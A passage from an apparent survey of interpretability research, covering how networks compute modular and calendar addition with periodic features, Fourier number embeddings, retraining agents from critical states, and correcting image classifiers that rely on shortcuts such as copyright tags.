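If c is right, the dial has made a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. Any other c leaves the dial somewhere else and scores lower. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and in the small example two are enough to widen the gap considerably:

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
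|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Extra frequencies matter more with a prime as large as 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the right answer's.

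### Evidence from weights, activations and removal

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights, measuring how strongly the embeddings varied at each of the 56 possible frequencies. Only six had any noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An arbitrary table of numbers would have varied at all 56. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores were almost entirely a mixture of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their size left over.

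Each of the ten patterns corresponds to a direction in the activations of the 512 neurons. Along these directions, the researchers found the cosines and sines of w(a + b) required by the identities, and each fit explained over 90% of the variation. They also traced some of the multiplication to the attention layer. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by its attention weight, and in two of the four heads both factors varied mainly at the same frequency.

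The most convincing evidence came from removing or replacing parts of the network's computation. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions worse. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. Few explanations of a network have passed a test in which they replace most of its computation.

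### Progress that the test scores missed

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking. From the test scores alone, it looked as if the network had learned nothing useful for thousands of passes and then learned everything at once.

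Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it shows how well the network would do by rotation alone.
- Excluded loss removes those five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it shows how well the network would do without rotation, mostly from memory.

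In the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell, which means the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually switching from memorisation to rotation, but the remaining memorised answers still spoiled its results on new pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, when the network removed the memorised part. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, because rotation needs less total weight than a memorised table. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure.

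These measures are of limited use as a warning system. The key frequencies differ from one training run to the next, so the researchers had to finish training before they knew which ones to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that people usually get progress measures this way, after training has finished. For this task, researchers can avoid the problem by computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. But even with the right frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

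However, the general idea that two solutions compete has led to predictions. According to the survey, Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that the memorising and generalising parts of a network compete under weight decay. They predicted that a network could therefore also lose its general solution after learning it ("ungrokking"), and then confirmed this.

### A similar network with a different algorithm

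Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and all four used rotation, with three or four key frequencies each. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that transformers do not always do modular addition this way. They trained two networks on the same task with the prime 59. One, an ordinary transformer, learned rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed the attention to treat every input alike, so the attention heads could no longer multiply.

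The second network also got every sum right and arranged the numbers in circles, but it took the midpoint of its two inputs instead of adding angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is near. The method is called the Pizza algorithm because the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

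Its weakness is near the centre, where all the slices meet. With the prime 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. On the dial, 5 and 4 are neighbours, while 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their halfway point is close to the centre. In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's score is multiplied by

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

which is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3. The Clock algorithm would score the right answer at 1 both times.

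Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart. In the second network, the right answer's score did depend on the distance between the inputs. When they cut the network down to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles at once makes up for the weak spots. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

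The researchers then trained many networks with attention set between fixed and normal. As attention got stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Many used neither, since only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict measure. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. These runs included many with weakened attention, so the share among ordinary transformers might be quite different.

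None of this makes Nanda and colleagues' explanation wrong for the networks they studied. But a researcher could not have known which algorithm the network was running from perfect accuracy and a neat circle of numbers alone.

### Circles inside language models

Nobody trains a language model specifically to add on a dial, yet similar circles turn up there. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that the number embeddings of several models vary periodically. (Fourier features are sines and cosines of a number at different periods.) Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number a by a position on a line and on four circles:

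a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a circle together make a helix, so this shape is called a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

To test whether the models used the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum, such as 30 + 12, and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix's version of another number, such as 45. They then measured how much the score for the new answer, 57, went up. In GPT-J, an older open model, the helix raised the score by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activations for the new number and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

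Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build the helix for a + b, and that later layers turn it into the answer. From this they conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. The helix for the answer is good evidence that the model adds on circles, but the Clock algorithm also requires multiplication, and they could not isolate that step. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. The helix fit less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

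Periodic patterns can also mean very little. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a later paper by Zhou and others, shows that even a count of how often each number occurs in text has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. People favor round numbers, and a network could pick up that habit without gaining a feature it can use for arithmetic, so the replacement experiments matter more than the pictures of circles.

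*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a May 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model using its circles for something other than sums. The full account is in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It does not use a dial with 12 positions, as one might guess from the small networks, even though other researchers had already found the months arranged in a circle in its activations.

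The model uses the decimal circles for the addition. Each gives the sum's remainder for its period: 6 + 8 leaves 0 on the circle with period 2, 4 on the one with period 5, and 4 on the one with period 10. Together with the larger circles, these remainders identify the sum as 14.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama usually answered February. When they copied from a month question into a sum, Llama gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114). It never answered with a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers even though both mean September, which rules out a representation with only 12 positions at that stage.

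The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activations. In about 17 of the 28, one reading responds to the month, weekday or hour and the other to the number to add. This could be the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark were looking for, but on ordinary sums both readings responded to both numbers.

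The researchers could also change the answer by turning all the circles to a new sum, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The paper also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. Still, the explanation helps to locate a fault. For many month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the activations contained the correct sum, 30, so the error came in converting that sum to a month.

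Goodfire says its researchers would not have found the mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers. In this case, an explanation of one network helped researchers study another, although it also led to a wrong guess about months.

### Giving a model the circles before training

Most language models read a long number in pieces, or tokens. Llama 3.2 splits 12345.6789 into five tokens and has to learn how they fit together. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that models they trained from scratch to add numbers used only the slowly varying features and were less accurate than pre-trained ones. Giving an untrained model the number embeddings from a pre-trained model fixed this problem. That suggests good embeddings can be enough to fix it, but the borrowed embeddings contained everything the other model had learned about numbers, so the improvement may not be due to the periodic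 part alone.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, built the periodic part by hand. Their Fourier number embedding, or FoNE, represents a whole number x with one token, using a pair of values for each power of ten:

cos(2πx/10ⁱ), sin(2πx/10ⁱ) for i = 1, 2, 3, …

The number 18 is eight tenths of a turn around the circle with period 10, which gives the pair (0.31, −0.95), and 18 hundredths of a turn around the circle with period 100, which gives (0.43, 0.90). Shorter periods cover the digits after a decimal point. The method fills the rest of the list with zeros and adds the list to the model's ordinary embedding. It reads an answer by taking two entries of the last layer's activations for each digit and picking the digit whose point on the circle is nearest to them.

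The circles with shorter periods add precision. On the circle with period 100, 18 and 19 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, so a little noise does less harm. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) points out that an embedding with d entries can hold at most d/2 digits, and that FoNE doesn't do any arithmetic itself, so the model still has to learn how to add.

Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights from scratch and compared FoNE with two common ways of splitting numbers, into single digits or into chunks of several characters. In the version they published in 2026, FoNE needed 64 times less data than either to reach 99% accuracy on adding six-digit decimals. It used three times fewer tokens per number than chunks and six times fewer than digits. It was the only method to get every answer right on more than 100,000 test problems across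 the tasks in the comparison.

These gains are large, and the training procedure stayed the same. The circles are also fixed, so gradient descent can't distort them as it can distort a heatmap or probe used as a penalty. The idea has spread a little. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses a similar encoder with periods from a thousandth to a trillion, plus separate terms for a number's size and sign.

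### Whether the embedding needed the explanation

Zhou and colleagues say that the periodic features inside language models inspired FoNE, and there is no reason to doubt it. But other people drew much the same design from earlier work. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) encodes shop prices for a language model with sines and cosines, and cites as its source two papers from 2020, published before anyone had reverse-engineered modular addition. The original transformer of 2017 already encoded each word's position with sines and cosines.

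Mathematics alone can also lead to such encodings. Adding 4 to a number turns each circle by a fixed angle, whatever the number was. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) derives this property and uses it to explain why such encodings make addition easy. FoNE also isn't a close copy of what researchers found in language models, since it leaves out the line and the circles with periods 2 and 5. What remains is close to ordinary decimal notation, with each digit drawn as a point on a circle.

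Unlike the digit and chunk methods, FoNE both uses periodic features and puts the whole number into one token, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with circles. A fairer comparison is with BitTokens, the method that *Efficient numeracy* proposes, which also uses one token per number but fills it with the number's binary code. *Efficient numeracy* judges FoNE unsuitable by its own criteria, partly because multiplication is complicated in a sine-based code. The paper is promoting a competing method, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If a binary code works as well, a model can do good arithmetic with embeddings that look nothing like the circles in GPT-J or Llama.

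The interpretability work gave Zhou and colleagues evidence that transformers can use periodic features for arithmetic, and a reason to try them before many other encodings. It also showed that training doesn't reliably produce these features. *Convergent Evolution* reports that when models learn addition from scratch, whether circles form depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens and which version of gradient descent trains it. The interpretability work probably saved some searching, but an engineer who knew the mathematics could have built FoNE without looking inside a language model.

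## Retraining game and robot agents from explanations of their behaviour

Zhou and colleagues gave a model its number circles before training began. Other researchers have used explanations to improve trained agents that had stopped getting better. Retraining such an agent from scratch is expensive, and training it for longer often gains little. Knowing which moments decided its score might help, because the agent could then practise them. The explanation therefore has to identify important moments, rather than important parts of the screen as the heatmaps of Atari agents did.

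### Finding the steps that decide the score

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained a second network, called a mask network, to find these moments. It builds on StateMask, a 2023 method by some of the same researchers. At every time step, the mask network takes in the current state and outputs 0 or 1. The agent acts as usual if the output is 0 and takes a random action instead if it is 1.

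The aim is to replace as many actions as possible without lowering the score. Cheng and colleagues assume that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, so the masked agent can't be expected to outscore the original. The mask network therefore only has to keep the score as high as it can. It could do this by never replacing anything, so it also earns a small bonus for each replacement:

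R′ = R + α · m

Here R is the ordinary reward, m is the mask network's output and α sets the size of the bonus. The mask network should learn to output 1 on an empty road, where a driving agent can steer slightly at random without consequences, and 0 beside another car, where a random action could cause a crash. A step's importance is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 at that step.

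To test these explanations, the researchers took the stretch of each run with the highest importance, made the agent act at random there, and measured the change in reward:

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

In this formula, d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. An explanation scores well if a short stretch accounts for a large change. In all eight tasks studied, the mask network scored higher than a random choice of steps.

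This test is a real intervention, which most claims based on heatmaps lacked. But it closely resembles what the mask network was trained to do, so a good result is not very surprising. A good result also shows only that a step mattered to the reward, not why the agent acted as it did.

### Practising from critical states

RICE then trains the agent further, repeating these steps:

1. With probability p, run the original agent through an episode, find the most important step, and reset the simulator to that state.
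2. Otherwise, begin from an ordinary starting state.
3. Let the agent continue from there, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
4. Update the agent's policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

The bonus in the third step is λ · ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖², where s is the state the agent has just reached. The network f has fixed random weights, and a second network, f̂, learns to predict f's output. Its predictions are good for states that come up often and poor for new ones, so new states earn a larger bonus. Without such a bonus, an agent with a bad habit could return to a critical state and repeat the habit.

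The ordinary starting states matter too. In one task, the agent alters malicious programs until a detector no longer recognises them, which security researchers do to find weaknesses in detectors. The original agent succeeded in 33.8% of 500 test runs, and further training raised this to 38.8%. An agent that practised only from critical states succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began from such states, but only 36.2% of runs from the normal start. It had learned to handle situations it rarely reached by itself. Mixing the two kinds of starting state raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%. In most tasks, the best mixture used critical states for a quarter or half of the episodes.

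Cheng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for choosing critical states. It limits how far the retrained agent can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ constant · ε/(1 − γ)² · maxₛ [d*(s) / d̂(s)]

Here ε measures how much the agent could still gain by improving single actions, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The last factor compares how often an optimal agent visits a state, d*(s), with how often the method for picking critical states selects it, d̂(s). If an optimal agent spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up only 1% of the selected ones, the factor is at least 10. The agent may therefore do badly in states that an optimal agent visits often but that are rarely selected for training.

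They argue that picking critical states is like sampling from a better agent's experience, and that a better agent covers the optimal agent's states more fully. The second claim is an assumption that they check only for a problem with two states, and it can fail in larger problems. An agent that always takes the second-best road may score higher than one that chooses roads at random, but only the random one ever sees the best road. Even if the assumption holds, the experiments are better evidence than the guarantee, because the argument lowers only an upper bound on the shortfall and not necessarily the shortfall itself.

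### Results against random restarts

The most informative comparison replaced the mask network with a random choice of which moments of a run to restart from. The agent still practised from a mixture of states and earned the exploration bonus. Four of the tasks used simulated robots, and a fifth used a car that had to cross traffic. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Before | Further training only | Random restarts | Restarts from critical states |
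|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Robot arm | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| Running cheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

Restarting from critical states gave the best result every time, but for the hopper, walker and cheetah it beat random restarts by less than half a percent. For the hopper, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the results with random restarts. Most of the improvement on these three tasks came from training for longer.

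In the driving task, by contrast, restarting the agent from critical states gave 5.3 points more than random restarts, with standard deviations below 2 points. Random restarts were worse than ordinary further training, so choosing the right moments seems to have mattered a great deal. The pattern was the same in a task where the agent defends a computer network. Cheng and colleagues also found clearer advantages on versions of the robot tasks that gave no reward until the robot had moved a certain distance.

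In one driving example, the agent's car crossed two lanes and hit another car. The mask network marked the lane change as the critical step, well before the collision. After retraining, the agent took another route and reached its destination.

The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and an agent that already visits most of the useful states. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their original agent kept getting stuck near the start, so its runs contained no useful states to return to, and RICE offered no benefit beyond its exploration bonus.

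The explanations also helped the researchers find a fault in the malware task's reward. The agent often applied the same change to a file several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask network rated only the first change as important. The researchers found that the reward compared the detector's latest score with its score for the original file, so a useless repetition could still earn points. After they corrected this and tripled the rewards for intermediate steps, a new agent succeeded in 72.0% of runs, compared with 42.2% under the old reward and 57.5% for RICE in the main comparison. In this task, using explanations to correct the reward helped more than using them to choose the agent's starting states, although the larger intermediate rewards may account for part of the gain.

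### Important steps and mistakes

A step can be important without being a mistake. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may already know the best action in a critical state, in which case practising there is of little use. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, take this further and argue that methods like RICE don't explain why an agent falls short. They look for "misleading" actions instead, using

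l(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The maximum is over all the actions a′ it could have taken.

Suppose three actions would lead to total rewards of 10, 6 and 2, so a random choice averages 6. If the agent takes the first action, it does 4 points better than chance, and the mask network should treat the step as important. Liu and Zhu's measure is 0, because no other action would have done better. If the agent takes the second action, it does no better than chance, so the mask network need not treat the step as important. But Liu and Zhu's measure is 4, because the best action would have earned 4 more points. The mask network did mark the bad lane change in the driving example, but it isn't trained specifically to find mistakes.

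Liu and Zhu also infer what reward r̂ the agent behaves as if it were pursuing, and compare it with the real reward r. They train a new policy on

r + θ · (r − r̂)

where the method learns how large θ should be in each situation, and they limit how often the policy may repeat the misleading actions. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots. One weak point is that they treat the agent as a black box and estimate Q from an imitation of its recorded behaviour. If the imitation is poor, the method may correct mistakes that the agent doesn't make.

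Other work extends the mask network. For example, *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) gives each of several cooperating agents its own mask network to find moments that matter to the group.

### Restarting a language model at its first error

The recent method most similar to RICE trains language models to solve problems in several steps. Usually the training program checks only the final answer and gives every step the same credit. If a model makes its first mistake in step eight, training also discourages the seven good steps before it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model itself finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, goes back to just before that step and writes four new endings. Training favours the endings that do better than the group's average, and neither rewards nor penalises the steps they share. The rest of the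 training data comes from four complete attempts starting from the original question, much as RICE mixes in ordinary starting states.

Samanta and colleagues calculate how much well-chosen restarts could help if the model always knew where it had room to improve. Let p be the share of situations where it can improve. When there is little to gain elsewhere, well-chosen restarts need about p² times as many samples as random ones and improve the model about 1/p times as much per update. If p is 1/10, they need about a hundredth of the samples and improve the model about ten times as much per update. Real models don't reach this ideal.

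In the experiments, models with 7 and 14 billion weights trained on 400 competition mathematics problems. The method had the best score on seven of ten tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning for the larger model, and on six for the smaller one. Random restarts did about as well as no restarts. On programming problems, the method reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either alternative.

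Surprisingly, the larger model did not improve on the kind of problem used for training. On new competition problems from the same collection, it scored 26.0% before any training and 25.5% after training with the method. Its largest gains were on other tests, and some of those gains varied widely between runs. It is hard to see why learning to repair mistakes in competition problems would help with physics questions but not with new competition problems.

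The model also often misjudged where its mistakes began. Samanta and colleagues compared where it located errors in its solutions to programming problems with where Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, located them. About half of the restarts came at or before the first error Claude identified, and the other half came after it, so they kept the error. At least one of the four new endings was correct in 28.7% of the first group and 16.3% of the second.

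This suggests that accurate explanations help, but the position of the restarts could also explain the result. The model tended to choose fairly early steps, while the random restarts were spread evenly. An early restart is more likely to avoid the error and also leaves more of the solution to rewrite. A better control would pick random steps with the same distribution of positions as the model's choices. If that control did just as well, the model's judgement about each particular error would add little.

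Other recent methods identify decisive moments differently. *CARL* (2025) uses the entropy of the model's choice of action to identify critical situations, and updates the model only on actions from those situations. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model review past behaviour and suggest how to change the policy. In a key-fetching task, the largest changes came at the same moments where a known good policy differed most from the original.

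### Passing memories to new agents

All these methods return an agent to its own decisive moments. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, instead gave one agent's decisive moments to other agents. Their agent combines a neural network with a small memory of particular states. The memory mainly stores states whose value the network estimates badly, and the agent blends the two estimates:

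V = β · V_memory + (1 − β) · V_network

The weight β approaches 1 as the current state gets closer to a stored state. After training, the agent performs the task once more while the program records each memory the agent uses, the memory's value, the action taken and β. For each memory, the program keeps only the entry with the highest β, and it discards entries where β is below 0.5. This leaves a short list of states and actions, with entries such as "turn right at this square".

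The list is probably faithful, because each entry supplied most of the agent's value estimate at that moment. But the entries may not have been the key decisions, since a high β only means that the agent was close to a state in its memory. One could test whether they were by deleting a memory and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

When a new agent comes close enough to a listed state, it takes the listed action and adopts the listed value. In other states, it has to learn what to do for itself. This resembles the chess student network that copied a stronger player's moves in selected positions, except that the new agent follows the listed actions from the start.

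The first tests used two small grids, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes and took explanations from the best one after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 episodes. They gave each explanation to a separate group of 12 new agents. The agents given the final explanation solved both grids in about 250 episodes. Those given earlier explanations also learned quickly, but usually ended up with worse results.

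Blakeman and Mareschal compare this to learning from a novice. Part of the problem may be that the advice stays fixed throughout training, so an agent that receives a bad action can't replace it after finding a better one. Advice that faded as the agent gained experience might do less harm.

They also tried lists of entries drawn at random from the memories that the best agent had used. On the grids, these worked nearly as well as the proper explanations, so selecting the entries by β added little. Selection mattered much more in the valley task on which RICE had failed, where 50 new agents received explanations from the best of 50 original agents. There, agents with random entries did substantially worse than those with proper explanations, perhaps because the task involves a larger range of situations and a few random memories covered too little of it.

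The best agents in the valley task reached about the same score with or without an explanation. The explanation raised the average because more agents found a strategy that the best original agent had already discovered. The faster learning also depends on first training dozens of agents and choosing the best, and the learning curves don't include that training. No group received the best agent's complete sequence of actions, so the experiments don't show whether agents learn better from a short explanation than from a full demonstration.

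### Predicting explanations that the environment supplies

In the third design, the explanations came from the program running the simulation rather than from a model. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated rooms, where the program used the right answer to fill in a sentence template. Because these explanations gave extra information about the task rather than describing the agent, the question of whether they were faithful to the agent does not arise.

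The agent had to find the odd one out among four objects. In the two-dimensional version, the objects differed in colour, shape, texture and position. One object was unique in one feature, and the other features came in pairs. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple, while two of the four were triangles and two were pentagons. The agent had to compare all four objects, because a feature that looked unique among three might be shared by the fourth.

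When the agent stood next to an object, the program described it. After the agent chose, the program explained the result, for instance that the choice was correct because the object was uniquely striped. The agent had an extra output that learned to predict these sentences, but it never received them as input. Training added the prediction error to the agent's loss with a small weight (0.033 in the main experiments). Since the extra output used the same internal memory as the policy, learning to predict the sentences also changed the information available to the policy. The agent needed no explanations at test time.

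| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, two-dimensional room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experimenting, easy levels | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experimenting, hard levels | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. In the two-dimensional room, agents without explanations solved the task reliably only when position was the relevant feature. They partly solved it when the relevant feature was colour, and learned little about shape or texture.

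In the experimenting task, the agent had to discover which feature determined the reward. In each of the first three trials, it could use a "magic wand" to change the colour, shape or texture of one object, and it earned a reward only if it then picked an object that was unique in that feature. On the fourth trial it had no wand, each of three objects was unique in a different way, and the right choice earned ten times the usual reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to use the early trials to identify the feature.

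Another experiment tested whether explanations could change what an agent relied on. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could identify it by any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the uniquely coloured object 55% of the time. With the same reward, agents whose explanations mentioned only shape chose by shape 88% of the time, and the corresponding figures for texture and colour were 86% and 96%.

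In this experiment, agents could learn which feature to use from the explanations but not from the reward. The improvement in the ordinary odd-one-out task is better evidence that explanations make learning easier, because an agent could in principle have learned everything in that task from the reward.

Several controls support this. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing helped somewhat on the basic task, though the agent learned much more slowly. They did not help with experimenting. Training the agent to reproduce the whole image gave it far more information, but was neither necessary nor enough. Most conditions had only two to five training runs, though the main differences are too large for this to matter much.

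Giving the agent the explanations as inputs did not help. When the agent also had to predict them, the inputs made learning worse, probably because it could copy the sentence from input to output without learning anything about the objects. The agent can also easily ignore an input, whereas training changes the network when it makes an error in a required output. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether showing the agent each explanation just after its prediction would help.

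Predicting explanations doesn't always work, however. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal, who found no improvement from using explanations as outputs in language tasks. The method also needs correct explanations, and few real tasks come with a program that can generate them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could write them, but note that people may not understand some problems, such as predicting protein structure, well enough to explain them.

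## Correcting what image classifiers base their answers on

Lampinen and colleagues used explanations to steer an agent towards using colour, shape or texture. Similarly, an image classifier can often learn to label photographs by either the object or a shortcut. If it learns the shortcut, its test score will still look fine if the test pictures contain the shortcut too.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

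Lapuschkin and colleagues found a case of this in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses well. In heatmaps made with the same method the researchers used on Atari agents, the network's was bright on the horse and rider, but the older classifier's was bright in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. In almost a decade, nobody seems to have noticed that these tags were more common in photographs of horses.

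To test this reading, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

People call this a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he didn't see their faces.

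A person found the tag by looking at heatmaps one by one, which is impractical for thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated part of the search with a method called spectral relevance analysis. It computes a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones. A person then only has to look at a few maps from each group. For horses, the method found four groups. In one, the heatmaps were bright on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they were bright on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

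The method also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the program pads the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

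Since the method groups heatmaps by where they are bright, it should work best for shortcuts that appear apart from the object in the image. It could easily miss one that lies on the object, such as an unusual colour. Someone also has to decide which groups are a problem, because while a tag is clearly not part of a horse, hurdles are fair evidence that a horse is nearby.

### A penalty on the wrong pixels

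Two years earlier, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had proposed a way to correct such a classifier during training. A person marks the parts of a picture that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them:

loss = −Σₙ log(probability of the right class) + λ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)²

Here x_nd is pixel d of picture n, and A_nd is 1 if someone marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The penalty on this derivative discourages sensitivity to the marked pixels. It doesn't require sensitivity to other pixels, because a network that gives its answer a high probability may rightly have small gradients even on the object. The full formula also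 has a small standard penalty on the size of the weights.

The researchers' main image test used handwritten digits. In every training picture, they put a small grey square in a random corner, with a shade that depended on the digit. In the test pictures, the shades were random. An ordinary network got 55% of these right, compared with 96% when it trained and tested on pictures without squares. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, accuracy returned to about 96%.

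The strength λ is hard to set because developers normally choose such numbers by accuracy on held-out pictures. If those pictures contain the same shortcut, the network that uses it most may score best. Ross and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that the two parts of the loss start out at about the same size. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference.

They also tried to do without annotations. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained another network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels, then repeated the process. Each network has to find a different way to solve the task, and an expert can pick the one that bases its answers on the most sensible features. On the digits, the second network no longer relied on the squares, but some later ones did.

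Fel and colleagues point out that penalties on the gradient of the loss itself stop working once a network fits its training data exactly, because that gradient is then zero everywhere, even if the network uses only the shortcut. They attribute this weakness to Ross and colleagues' penalty, but the formula above seems to avoid it by adding up the log probabilities of all the classes. With two classes and a probability p for one of them, the derivative of this sum is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the network's score. That factor is close to 1 in magnitude when the network is confident and is zero only when the network is undecided.

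### An expert in the loop

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues made this kind of correction interactive, an approach they call explanatory interactive learning. The program picks a picture and shows a person its answer and a heatmap. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the heatmap highlights the wrong area, the person marks that area. The program then retrains, using either Ross and colleagues' penalty or counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label and random content in the marked area.

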